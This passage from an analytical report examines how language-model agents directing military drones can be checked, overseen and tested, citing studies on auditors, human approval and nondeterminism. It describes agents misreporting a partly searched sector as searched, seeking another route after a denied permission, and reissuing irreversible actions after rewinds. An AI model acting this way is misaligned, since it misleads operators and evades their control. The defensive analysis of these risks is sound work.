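Isolating the steps made the problem worse, because the model could not see the history at later steps and undo an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that the consequences could expose a bad move. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. The hard moves differed greatly between models, so votes from several models might catch more of these errors, at least where the models are about equally good.

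For an orchestrator, small, fully specified steps are much easier to check. Examples are turning a list of lane boundaries into waypoints and working out which drone has enough battery to reach a point, although conventional software can do both without a vote.

### What each kind of verifier can see

The model can review its own step, a second model can review it, software can compare the result with a sensor reading, or a program can test a plan against formal rules. The value of each check depends largely on the information it adds.

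| Check | What it compares | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | A step with the text the model already has | A route that contradicts an order still in the context | A false note that the model accepts as fact |
| Second model | A step with the order and reports, read afresh | A lane marked finished when telemetry shows half a path | A truck under a net that both models take for a hedge |
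| Sensor check | A claimed result with a measurement | A drone that has not arrived | A false height, if the check uses the same faulty barometer |
| Formal plan check | A plan with fixed rules and a map | A route that crosses the hospital boundary | A hospital that is missing from the map |

Self-review gives a model another attempt at interpreting the information it already has, but no new information. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-review does not reliably improve reasoning unless something outside the model grounds it.

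A second model has the same limitation if it reads only the first model's account. Wang and colleagues judged how many of their failed runs three kinds of check could have reached, meaning only that the check could have observed the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. An independent model that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached 74% of the runs, comparing the agents' beliefs with the environment could have reached 43%, and tests with known answers 21%. They did not rerun the tasks with the checks in place, and a model annotated the runs, so these figures can help decide where to try a check, but they don't measure how well it would work.

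Ma and colleagues did run such a system, the one described earlier in which an auditor inspects the agent's work but cannot change it. The auditor sees the agent's report, which tells it where to look, but not the reasoning behind it, and must find its own evidence in the environment. Qwen 3.7-Plus's score rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 20.0% to 34.3% on part of OSWorld 2.0. The same model filled every role in each test, so the gains did not come from a more capable checker. As with the earlier results, the auditor may account for only part of them.

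Adding structure to an agent may also cause failures. Agent4Drone, which has a verification stage, failed some MultiUAV-Plat tasks that the simpler ReAct agent passed, but the two agents also differ in memory and planning, so the verification stage may not be the cause.

In a simple sensor check, software compares the drone's measured position with its destination before the model sends the next movement command. This would have detected the early return commands in DroneServer without requiring a model to interpret anything. The designer still has to choose a tolerance that allows for position error and wind, or the check would raise false alarms on correctly executed steps.

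In a formal plan check, a program steps through the plan before takeoff, or before a changed plan takes effect, using fixed rules about what each action requires and changes. For the hospital search, it could calculate each drone's remaining battery at every waypoint, check every leg of the route against the hospital boundary, and confirm that the lanes together cover the whole area. If the model had written 480 instead of 840 for the start of a lane, the program could detect the strip that no drone would search. A monitor can apply the same rules during the flight and override the model.

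A program that checks plans against fixed rules and a map doesn't make the kinds of mistakes that language models make, but its results are only as reliable as those rules and that map. Someone has to turn "keep out of the hospital" into a boundary and a minimum distance. If a language model does that translation and gets it wrong, the program will approve a bad plan every time. It also can't check whether the plan is a sensible way to find a truck.

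These limits favour using software to check decisions wherever it can settle the question and keeping model review for the rest. With the false-alarm figures used above, reviewing all 60 decisions would create about 0.3 new errors per mission. If software could verify 48 of them without false alarms, reviewing the other 12 would create only 0.06. In a related approach, Zhang used a small classifier to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the reading test from 81% to 86%, whereas revising every answer had lowered it to 72%. But on the causal test, the classifier blocked revisions that would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56% to 84%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

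### When replanning adds errors

When a check finds a problem, the agent usually has to make a new plan, which adds decisions that can each go wrong. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If each operation had a 1% chance of error, that would cut the chance of a run without errors from 82% to 45%. In flight, the extra operations also use battery and give the truck time to move.

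An agent that replans may change its actions but keep the false belief behind them. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents or their software responded to a problem in 34 cases, usually by replanning or trying again, but only four responses removed any of the error. In one system, the orchestrator often detected loops, but it then chose a different next action based on the same false belief, and the loop came back in another form.

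Something similar could happen in the hospital search. Suppose the agent believes the truck is in the northern half of sector B because it misread an early picture. The second drone finds nothing there, so the agent sends it back at a lower height, then from the other side, then with a different camera setting. Each new plan is reasonable if the truck is in the north, but the agent never reconsiders whether it is. To replan usefully, the agent would first identify which of its beliefs rest on direct observation and which it inferred.

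Returning to an earlier saved state may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A limit on repeated attempts is cruder but easier to build. For instance, after two failed searches of the same area, the orchestrator could make the agent discard its conclusion about the truck's position, or pass the problem to the operator if the link is working.

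Replanning can also weaken the goal. Suppose the second drone is too low on battery to finish its lane. The agent writes a new plan to "search the accessible part of sector B", the drone completes that plan, and the agent reports the sector as searched. A verifier that compares the result with the latest plan will find no error, because the plan no longer covers the whole sector. The mistake would also be hard to find in a log of individual steps, because each step correctly follows the plan in force at the time. How often agents weaken a goal this way on drone missions is unknown.

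The defence is to keep the original conditions for success where the replanning model cannot edit them. In the system that Ma and colleagues built, the planning model receives the original task in every round and may declare the work finished only when the audited results satisfy that task. It can also report that it is blocked, or ask the user for information or permission, which matters because some goals become impossible. A drone without enough battery cannot finish its lane however well the agent replans. The operator may be content with half a sector, but the agent should report the missing half and leave that decision to the operator.

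## Recoverable errors and actions that cannot be undone

An agent can replan around a mistake only if it still has options. A drone that has searched the wrong lane can search the right one as long as its battery lasts, but no new plan can undo a strike on the wrong truck.

### What remains possible after an error

An error is recoverable if some sequence of actions can still lead to an acceptable result. This depends on the drone's battery, position and communications, the time left, and which results count as acceptable. After a long detour, the second drone may be unable to finish its lane but still able to fly home. The error is then recoverable if the drone only has to return safely, but not if it also has to complete its part of the search.

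Researchers classify the actions of software agents in similar ways. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may be impossible to restore. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a class of compensatable actions, whose effects persist but can be offset, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which suits drones because nearly everything a drone does drains its battery. *Revisable by Design* ignores elapsed time when deciding what an agent can roll back, but the time a drone has spent in the air determines whether it can fly back.

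Suppose the second drone takes a wrong turn and flies back to where it was. The detour still used battery charge, and if the drone needed that charge to fly home, the error is unrecoverable.

A revealed position is harder to classify. If the truck's driver has seen the drone, flying away does not undo that. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same distinction for software, where restoring a local file does not prove that a disclosure has been undone. The drone's operator can compensate, for instance by moving the launch team, but this takes time and may not work.

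A drone's lost link to its operator may come back, so the loss is not irreversible in itself. But while the link is down, the operator cannot correct other errors, so a wrong route may be recoverable only by an agent on the drone.

Some weapons can be diverted after release. Suppose the operator or agent can abort a strike during the first eight seconds after release. If five seconds pass between an observation and its effect on the weapon, as in the earlier example of a drone's delays, the agent must observe the problem within three seconds of release. A person who needs 15 seconds to decide cannot abort in time.

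### A series of reversible steps

A drone can also run out of good options even if no single step looks irreversible. Suppose the second drone has ten minutes of battery left and is four minutes from home. The agent sends it to inspect three shapes, and each trip takes two and a half minutes out and back to the same point. After the first trip, the drone has three and a half minutes more battery than it needs to fly home, and after the second it has one. After the third, it is a minute and a half short and must land wherever it can, perhaps on a road.

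All three trips would pass a check that covered only whether the drone could return from each shape to its starting point. Before each trip, the agent has to compare the remaining charge with the charge needed to get home.

The order of steps can also matter. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues describe a software task in which an agent must recover coworkers' lost work and remove leaked passwords from a project's history. The agent can do both safely if it recovers the work first, but cleaning the history first permanently deletes that work.

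### Restoring a saved state

A software agent can sometimes recover from such a mistake by loading a saved copy of its earlier state. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that point, adds the note and lets the agent try again.

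They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the test software reported the first missed requirement to the agent. A run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions missed the same requirement. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
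| Continue, with another model screening every action | 34.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it was supposed to preserve. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent restored the originals, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

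Software can remove a false statement from a drone agent's context and keep a note about the failure, but it cannot restore the battery or return the truck to where it was. The closest comparison is therefore the version of AgentRewind that rewound the context without restoring the files, which did worse than continuing without a rewind. This may be because the restored context described files that had since changed. An orchestrator that rewinds an agent's context in flight should at least add current readings of position and battery.

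Drones also lack the test software that reported each failure. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on this outside feedback and cannot undo effects beyond the working files, such as a request sent over the network.

Rewinding can make an agent repeat an irreversible action. Wang and colleagues note that in current frameworks, an agent restored to an earlier state can reissue actions it already took, including payments. An agent rewound to a point before a weapon release could order the release again. The orchestrator therefore needs a record of irreversible actions that rewinding does not erase.

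### Two irreversible decisions out of sixty

Suppose two of the 60 decisions in the hospital search are irreversible, such as releasing a weapon and sending a drone too far to return. If each decision has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of these two is wrong is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, compared with 45% for at least one error in the whole mission. This seems a strong argument for concentrating checks on the two irreversible decisions and letting the agent repair its other mistakes.

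But the 2% figure includes only errors made at the irreversible steps. Suppose that at step 20 the agent mistakes a hospital supply truck for the target and records it as confirmed. At step 59 it decides to release a weapon at the confirmed target. That decision follows correctly from the record, so a test that gave the model an accurate record would not reveal the problem.

Suppose the two irreversible decisions come last, and that one in ten errors at the other 58 steps leaves a false belief that makes one of them wrong. Each earlier step then has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible error. The total chance is

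1 − 0.99² × 0.999⁵⁸ ≈ 7.5%

If a quarter of earlier errors had this effect, the total would be about 15%. Nobody has measured this proportion for drones. In the failed software runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median gap between the original error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs where human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake, the original error came before the marked step.

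### A person at the irreversible step

Human approval is practical for two decisions in a mission but hardly for 60. A person can also be held responsible for a strike and may know things the agent does not. Whether approval prevents many errors depends on what information the person sees and how carefully they check it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from a simulated office agent. In one example, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. The agent copies detailed invoices into a file, then asks to send it. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

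| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with related events linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers who saw more evidence approved fewer unsafe requests, but even with the best display they approved about a quarter of them. They also refused one in seven safe requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. In real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer, reviewers might be less alert.

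If a reviewer caught 76% of the direct errors at the two irreversible steps but none of those caused by the agent's earlier false beliefs, the chance of an irreversible error would fall only from 7.5% to 6.1%. Catching 76% of both kinds would lower it to 1.9%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the reviewer detecting false beliefs, which is difficult if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, such as "target confirmed".

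*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a web agent ordered food. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. For a strike, the display should include the original image of the truck and the time of the sighting. Hossain and colleagues likewise built their linked display from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them.

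Careful review takes time. While a reviewer spends 33 seconds on a decision, a drone flying at 12 metres per second covers about 400 metres, and a truck at 5 metres per second covers 165. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

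People may also approve actions out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Alertness can also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

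*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission. If an operator refuses a strike by one drone, the orchestrator should not let the agent order the same strike from another drone.

### Trust and distrust in military decisions

Experiments on military decisions conflict on whether people trust AI too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people identify briefly shown targets for simulated drone strikes. An AI then offered a random second opinion. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that the AI influenced two-thirds of participants, although they knew it was fallible. UC Merced, Holbrook's university, reports in *Study* that about 70% of first choices were right but only about 50% of final ones.

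*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite in experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust.

Training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, then offered them advice. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. They switched answers more often when told that the source had been extensively tested. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer less often was not always better.

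Participants in these experiments made or reconsidered a judgement about a target. An operator approving a strike at the end of a long mission must also judge whether the agent's earlier conclusions were right, and the experiments did not test this.

### Approving the plan or the action

An operator can approve the whole plan before takeoff, as with Fury, or approve an irreversible action just before it happens. Before takeoff, the operator usually has more time and a working link, and makes one decision instead of answering repeated prompts. But the plan cannot account for what the drones have yet to discover, and the agent may carry out the plan incorrectly.

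*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this division with 248 people and an agent that simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights. Of 717 tasks with a perfect plan, 235 still went wrong. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, much like sending a drone 480 metres east instead of 840. People who could edit plans also made some good ones worse.

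In one task, the agent had to choose from several suggested itineraries. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. When people had not edited the plan, letting them intervene during execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Approval during execution can therefore catch errors that a review of the plan cannot, though most attempts still failed. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, so newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

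An orchestrator can use both kinds of approval. Before takeoff, the operator approves the search area, the permitted targets and what the drones should do if the link fails. Before a strike, the operator approves a particular weapon, target and position. Conventional software should cancel the approval if any of these details changes or too much time passes, since the truck may have moved.

### When stopping is not safe

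If the operator refuses or cannot answer, the drone needs a default action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising web agents often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which made them less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks. Stopping a web agent usually just leaves the task unfinished, but a drone that stops its task in flight still has to stay airborne or land safely.

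The default for a weapon is normally not to release it. This avoids an irreversible strike, though it may leave friendly troops exposed if the target is about to attack them. The default for the drone itself depends on its situation. It can hover while it waits for the link, but this uses the battery it needs to get home. Returning home may take it across the hospital or lead an enemy to the launch team. Landing where it is could injure someone or let the enemy capture the drone.

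The operator should therefore approve several defaults with the plan, and before each command, conventional software should check that at least one will still be possible afterwards. The check has to use a permitted route. In the example of the three inspection trips, suppose the four-minute route home crosses the hospital and the way around takes six minutes. The drone could return safely after the first trip, but after the second it would have only five minutes of battery left, which is too little for the way around.

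## Predictability in a loop, run-to-run differences and weapons testing

An operator who approves a plan and default actions in case the link fails is predicting how the agent will act on them. This is difficult because the same agent, given the same order and drones, will probably fly the hospital search differently each time. How much these differences matter depends on what the operator needs to know in advance.

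### Four kinds of predictability

An operator might want to predict the model's next output, its whole sequence of actions, the mission's outcome, or the limits the drones will stay within.

| What to predict | Example in the hospital search |
|---|---|
| Next output | The model will now send the second drone to lane 3 |
| Sequence of actions | All 60 decisions, in order |
| Outcome | The drones will find the truck if it is in the area |
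| Limits | No drone will cross the hospital boundary |

Suppose two runs make the same decision 98% of the time when they face the same situation. The chance that all 60 decisions match is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, and about half of pairs will have diverged by the 35th decision. After their first different decision, the two runs face different situations and may have little in common. Both may still succeed, because the drones can search the northern lane first or last and still find the truck.

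A predictable sequence of actions doesn't guarantee a predictable outcome. Drones on a fixed route make the same turns every time, but whether they find a truck depends on where its driver goes.

Limits can hold even when outcomes vary. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke gave the model an order that would take its drone outside the permitted zone. No drone left the zone, although the same model configurations passed between 60% and 100% of their ordinary missions. DroneServer itself checks every command against the boundary, so the result depends much less on what the model decides. Zero breaches in 110 trials is still consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 3%. The boundary check also doesn't prevent mistakes inside the zone, such as searching the wrong field.

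For most purposes the operator needs to predict the outcome and the limits. The sequence matters more to other people in the area, such as a helicopter crew who need to know where the drones will be.

### One reviewed answer and a loop of decisions

Suppose a model only drafts plans, and a person reviews every plan before anything moves. A tester can collect a few hundred typical orders, have the model draft a plan for each one and score the plans. The orders in real use will resemble those in the test, and the model's plan for one order does not affect the next.

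In a loop, the model's actions help determine what it reads next. If it sends the second drone north, the next report describes the north. With two reasonable choices at each step, there are about a million possible sequences of 20 decisions and about 10¹⁸ of 60. Many lead to much the same situation, so far fewer differ in ways that matter, but a tester still can't list them in advance. The developer therefore no longer has the fixed set of inputs that made the first test possible.

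The operator also can no longer review each output. With the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, the median time was 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, reviewing all 60 decisions would take 33 minutes.

Test results are also a weaker guide to how an agent will perform in use. A model that answers 99% of test questions correctly should do about as well in use if the questions come from the same source. An agent's own behaviour partly determines the situations it faces, so changing the model or its instructions also changes those situations. Situations recorded with the old version may not represent those the new version encounters. Ross and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty when they trained programs on an expert's driving.

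Chen and colleagues observe that current models can solve very hard problems in a single forward pass (one run of the network's calculations) but fail at tasks lasting hours in ways that no single-step test reveals. They also find that researchers learn less from a single pass-or-fail result as tasks get longer, and increasingly study the whole trajectory instead.

American military doctrine may be moving from AI that gives answers for people to review towards AI that acts in a loop. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. In them, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in current practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational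 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Why two runs differ

Sampling is the most familiar cause of run-to-run differences. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If sending the second drone has a 90% probability and sending the third has 10%, two runs will agree on that decision 82% of the time. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

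Two runs can differ even at a temperature of zero because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, so the command a drone receives can depend on how busy the provider's server is.

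Changing the model version can have a much larger effect, as it did for Gemini Robotics on MissionBench. A new version can also do worse at a task the old one handled well, and a provider may replace a model without changing its name.

The remaining causes are outside the model. The same truck in the same place produces slightly different position readings on two flights, and wind moves the drones differently. If a drone's battery warning arrives a fifth of a second late, it may enter the context one step later, after the model has already sent the drone to a distant lane.

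### Measurements of repeated runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured run-to-run differences in programming agents. It collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, using three models and two agent frameworks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs of the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

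The average result can stay fairly steady across runs while results on individual tasks vary more. In the METR data described earlier, repeated runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, so about one task in six would end differently from one run to the next.

DroneServer's hover test provides the clearest measurement of variation for drones. Hold times varied widely, but the spread combines differences between models with differences between runs. By contrast, when a script ran the long survey twice, the two flights took almost exactly the same time.

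Outcomes can agree even when different models give the commands. Ramos Silva and Burke had models from five providers each fly an unseen mission on two real drones, and all ten flights succeeded. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because ten successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

### Making inference deterministic

Developers can remove the differences that arise inside the model. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

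He and colleagues then rewrote the routines that perform the additions so that the order no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. When an orchestrator's inference is slower, the drone acts on older information.

| Cause of the difference | Does deterministic inference remove it? |
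|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, at zero temperature or with the same random numbers |
| Batching on the server | Yes |
| New model version | No, unless the developer keeps the old version |
| Sensor noise | No |
| Timing of events | No |

Deterministic inference makes a run repeatable, since identical inputs produce identical outputs. It does not make behaviour predictable when the inputs change slightly. Suppose a deterministic model sends the second drone when the truck's position reads 840 metres and the third when it reads 841. Replaying the 840-metre reading always gives the same decision. But if the sensor is typically off by 10 metres, nobody can predict before the next flight which drone the model will send.

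Conventional software has thresholds like this too. A rule that sends the nearest drone switches to a different drone when that one becomes closer, but a programmer can calculate where this happens, and the switch does little harm because both drones are about equally far away. Nobody knows where all of a language model's thresholds are. They may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which two reports arrived, and one decision may be worse than the other.

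Repeatability can mislead a tester. If a deterministic agent passes the same simulated mission 100 times with identical inputs, the tester learns nothing after the first pass. The tester would learn far more by changing the wind, the truck's position and the timing of reports. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools a deterministic model can also expect it to work again under the same conditions, against every drone that runs the same software.

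### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on testing such systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before.

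The directive applies to weapon systems but not to unarmed platforms, so it would cover a strike like the one in Scout AI's demonstration, but not the hospital search if those drones carried no weapons. Its strictest reviews apply to most autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated them. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks can be a specific group under the definitions, but a model of tank cannot. A system whose agent is ordered to destroy one identified truck could therefore be semi-autonomous, while an order to destroy any truck of that type would leave the agent to select the target.

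These definitions are disputed. CSIS wants the rules to treat a software-run kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring an orchestrator more clearly under the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead.

The Department of Defense directive requires test evidence that gives "sufficient confidence" that a system will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The system must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Of the four kinds of predictability, the directive covers outcomes and limits. It does not require two runs to follow the same sequence.

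After the initial operational tests, any change to the system requires appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new operating states (variables or sets of variables that reflect the system's status) and may have to test the system's behaviour in each one. A change to the state transition matrix, which sets out how the system can move between states, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

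This approach suits a weapon with a few well-defined modes. If a missile can be safe, armed, searching, tracking or engaging, the matrix has 25 entries, and testers can examine each one. The approach is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because the agent's status includes its context, which changes at every step. A developer can keep the matrix small by putting the agent inside a conventional program with the same five modes. But a new model version could then behave quite differently in the "searching" mode without changing the matrix. Testers would have to rely on the general requirement to test any change.

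A modified autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive gives no numerical test for how much change requires a new review, and it sets no maximum error rate. It lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" among the matters for the department's research priorities.

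The department issued a separate manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. Responsibility for the tests is also changing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a new office is expected to handle developmental testing of autonomous systems, and a separate task force is expected to handle operational testing.

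### Regression tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether the change broke anything. In conventional software, if a test passed before the change and fails after it, the change is usually the cause.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at each of 100 test missions. If the developer repeats all 100 without changing anything, about nine missions that passed the first time will fail, and about nine that failed will pass. A developer who had reworded the prompt between the two rounds could easily attribute these differences to the new wording. Comparing the sequences of actions would be even less useful. If two runs agree on each decision 98% of the time, 70% of 60-step missions would show a difference although nothing had changed. The developer has to compare success rates over repeated runs, and check separately that the limits held.

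Replaying recorded reports from an old mission is cheaper than flying a new one, but it tests a new version of the model only until that version makes a different decision. If the old model sent the second drone north and the new one sends it south, the rest of the recording comes from a flight the new model did not order.

A developer should also repeat the tests after changing the software around the model, such as how it summarises the model's context, even if the model itself stays the same. This software runs the loop, stores memory and handles retries. Chen and colleagues conclude that it often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

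### Reconstructing an accident

After a drone flies over the hospital, an investigator would want to reproduce the mistake by running the same inputs through the same software. If the agent makes this mistake in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it would not appear in 100 repeats of the mission. With deterministic inference, one replay would be enough if the orchestrator had saved the exact context at each step and the same model version, settings and numerical routines were still available.

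A good record of a run is useful even if the run cannot be repeated exactly, because it shows what the model read and which command it issued. An investigator can then rerun that step many times with one sentence removed from the model's input, such as a false report that a lane was clear, and see whether the error becomes less frequent.

The record also has to cover the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these 26 runs, the dataset's human annotators had blamed a different agent. Wang and colleagues also note that when an agent retries a request, the model writes it again, so the wording may change. An investigator who finds two differently worded strike requests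 in a log might be unable to tell whether the agent made one decision or two, unless the orchestrator numbered the decisions.

Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI-written code rather than agents that command vehicles, but an orchestrator's log would need the same details, among others, for every mission.

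### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The legal review of a weapon depends on what the weapon can attack, how often it attacks something else, and under what conditions those findings hold. It doesn't require predicting every turn a drone will make. Run-to-run differences make the error rate harder to establish, but version changes are a more serious problem because a review of one version may be of little use in judging the next. If a provider updates a model every few months, the military has to keep using an old version, repeat the review, or show that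 the update makes no relevant difference.

A policy for counter-drone weapons shows how much can depend on that last judgement. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up their approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, and that approvers must use earlier test results from other parts of government. The official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the services must rely on a system's existing safety review for a given configuration and use until a material change introduces a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026)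 reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense for hardware that doesn't change. If a weapon used a language model, someone would have to decide whether a new model version or a reworded prompt was a material change, and might need to repeat much of the testing to find out.

### Shells, missiles and agents

Other weapons also vary from one use to the next. Nobody can predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, so armies fire many and measure the scatter. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. If the errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, 94% land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. A commander can plan with these figures without knowing where any one shell will fall. Directive 3000.09 also allows some risk, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended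 engagements to "acceptable levels".

This is a good reason not to reject an agent merely because two runs differ. If an agent found the truck in 99.9% of realistic missions and never crossed the hospital boundary, differences in its route would hardly matter.

The comparison is weaker when testers apply their results to new conditions. A slightly stronger wind moves a shell slightly further, so testers can fire at a few wind speeds and estimate the scatter at speeds in between. A language model may respond to a slightly different report with a completely different decision, so good results in two tested situations don't guarantee a good result in one that seems to lie between them. The size of the error also differs, because a shell aimed at a truck usually lands near it, whereas an agent that picks the wrong truck may direct an accurate weapon to the wrong street.

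Shells from the same batch also change little between testing and use. An agent's behaviour can change with its model version, its prompt and whatever the mission has added to its context. Agents that share a model can all make the same mistake, so 100 drones running one model may provide much less protection against error than 100 independent weapons.

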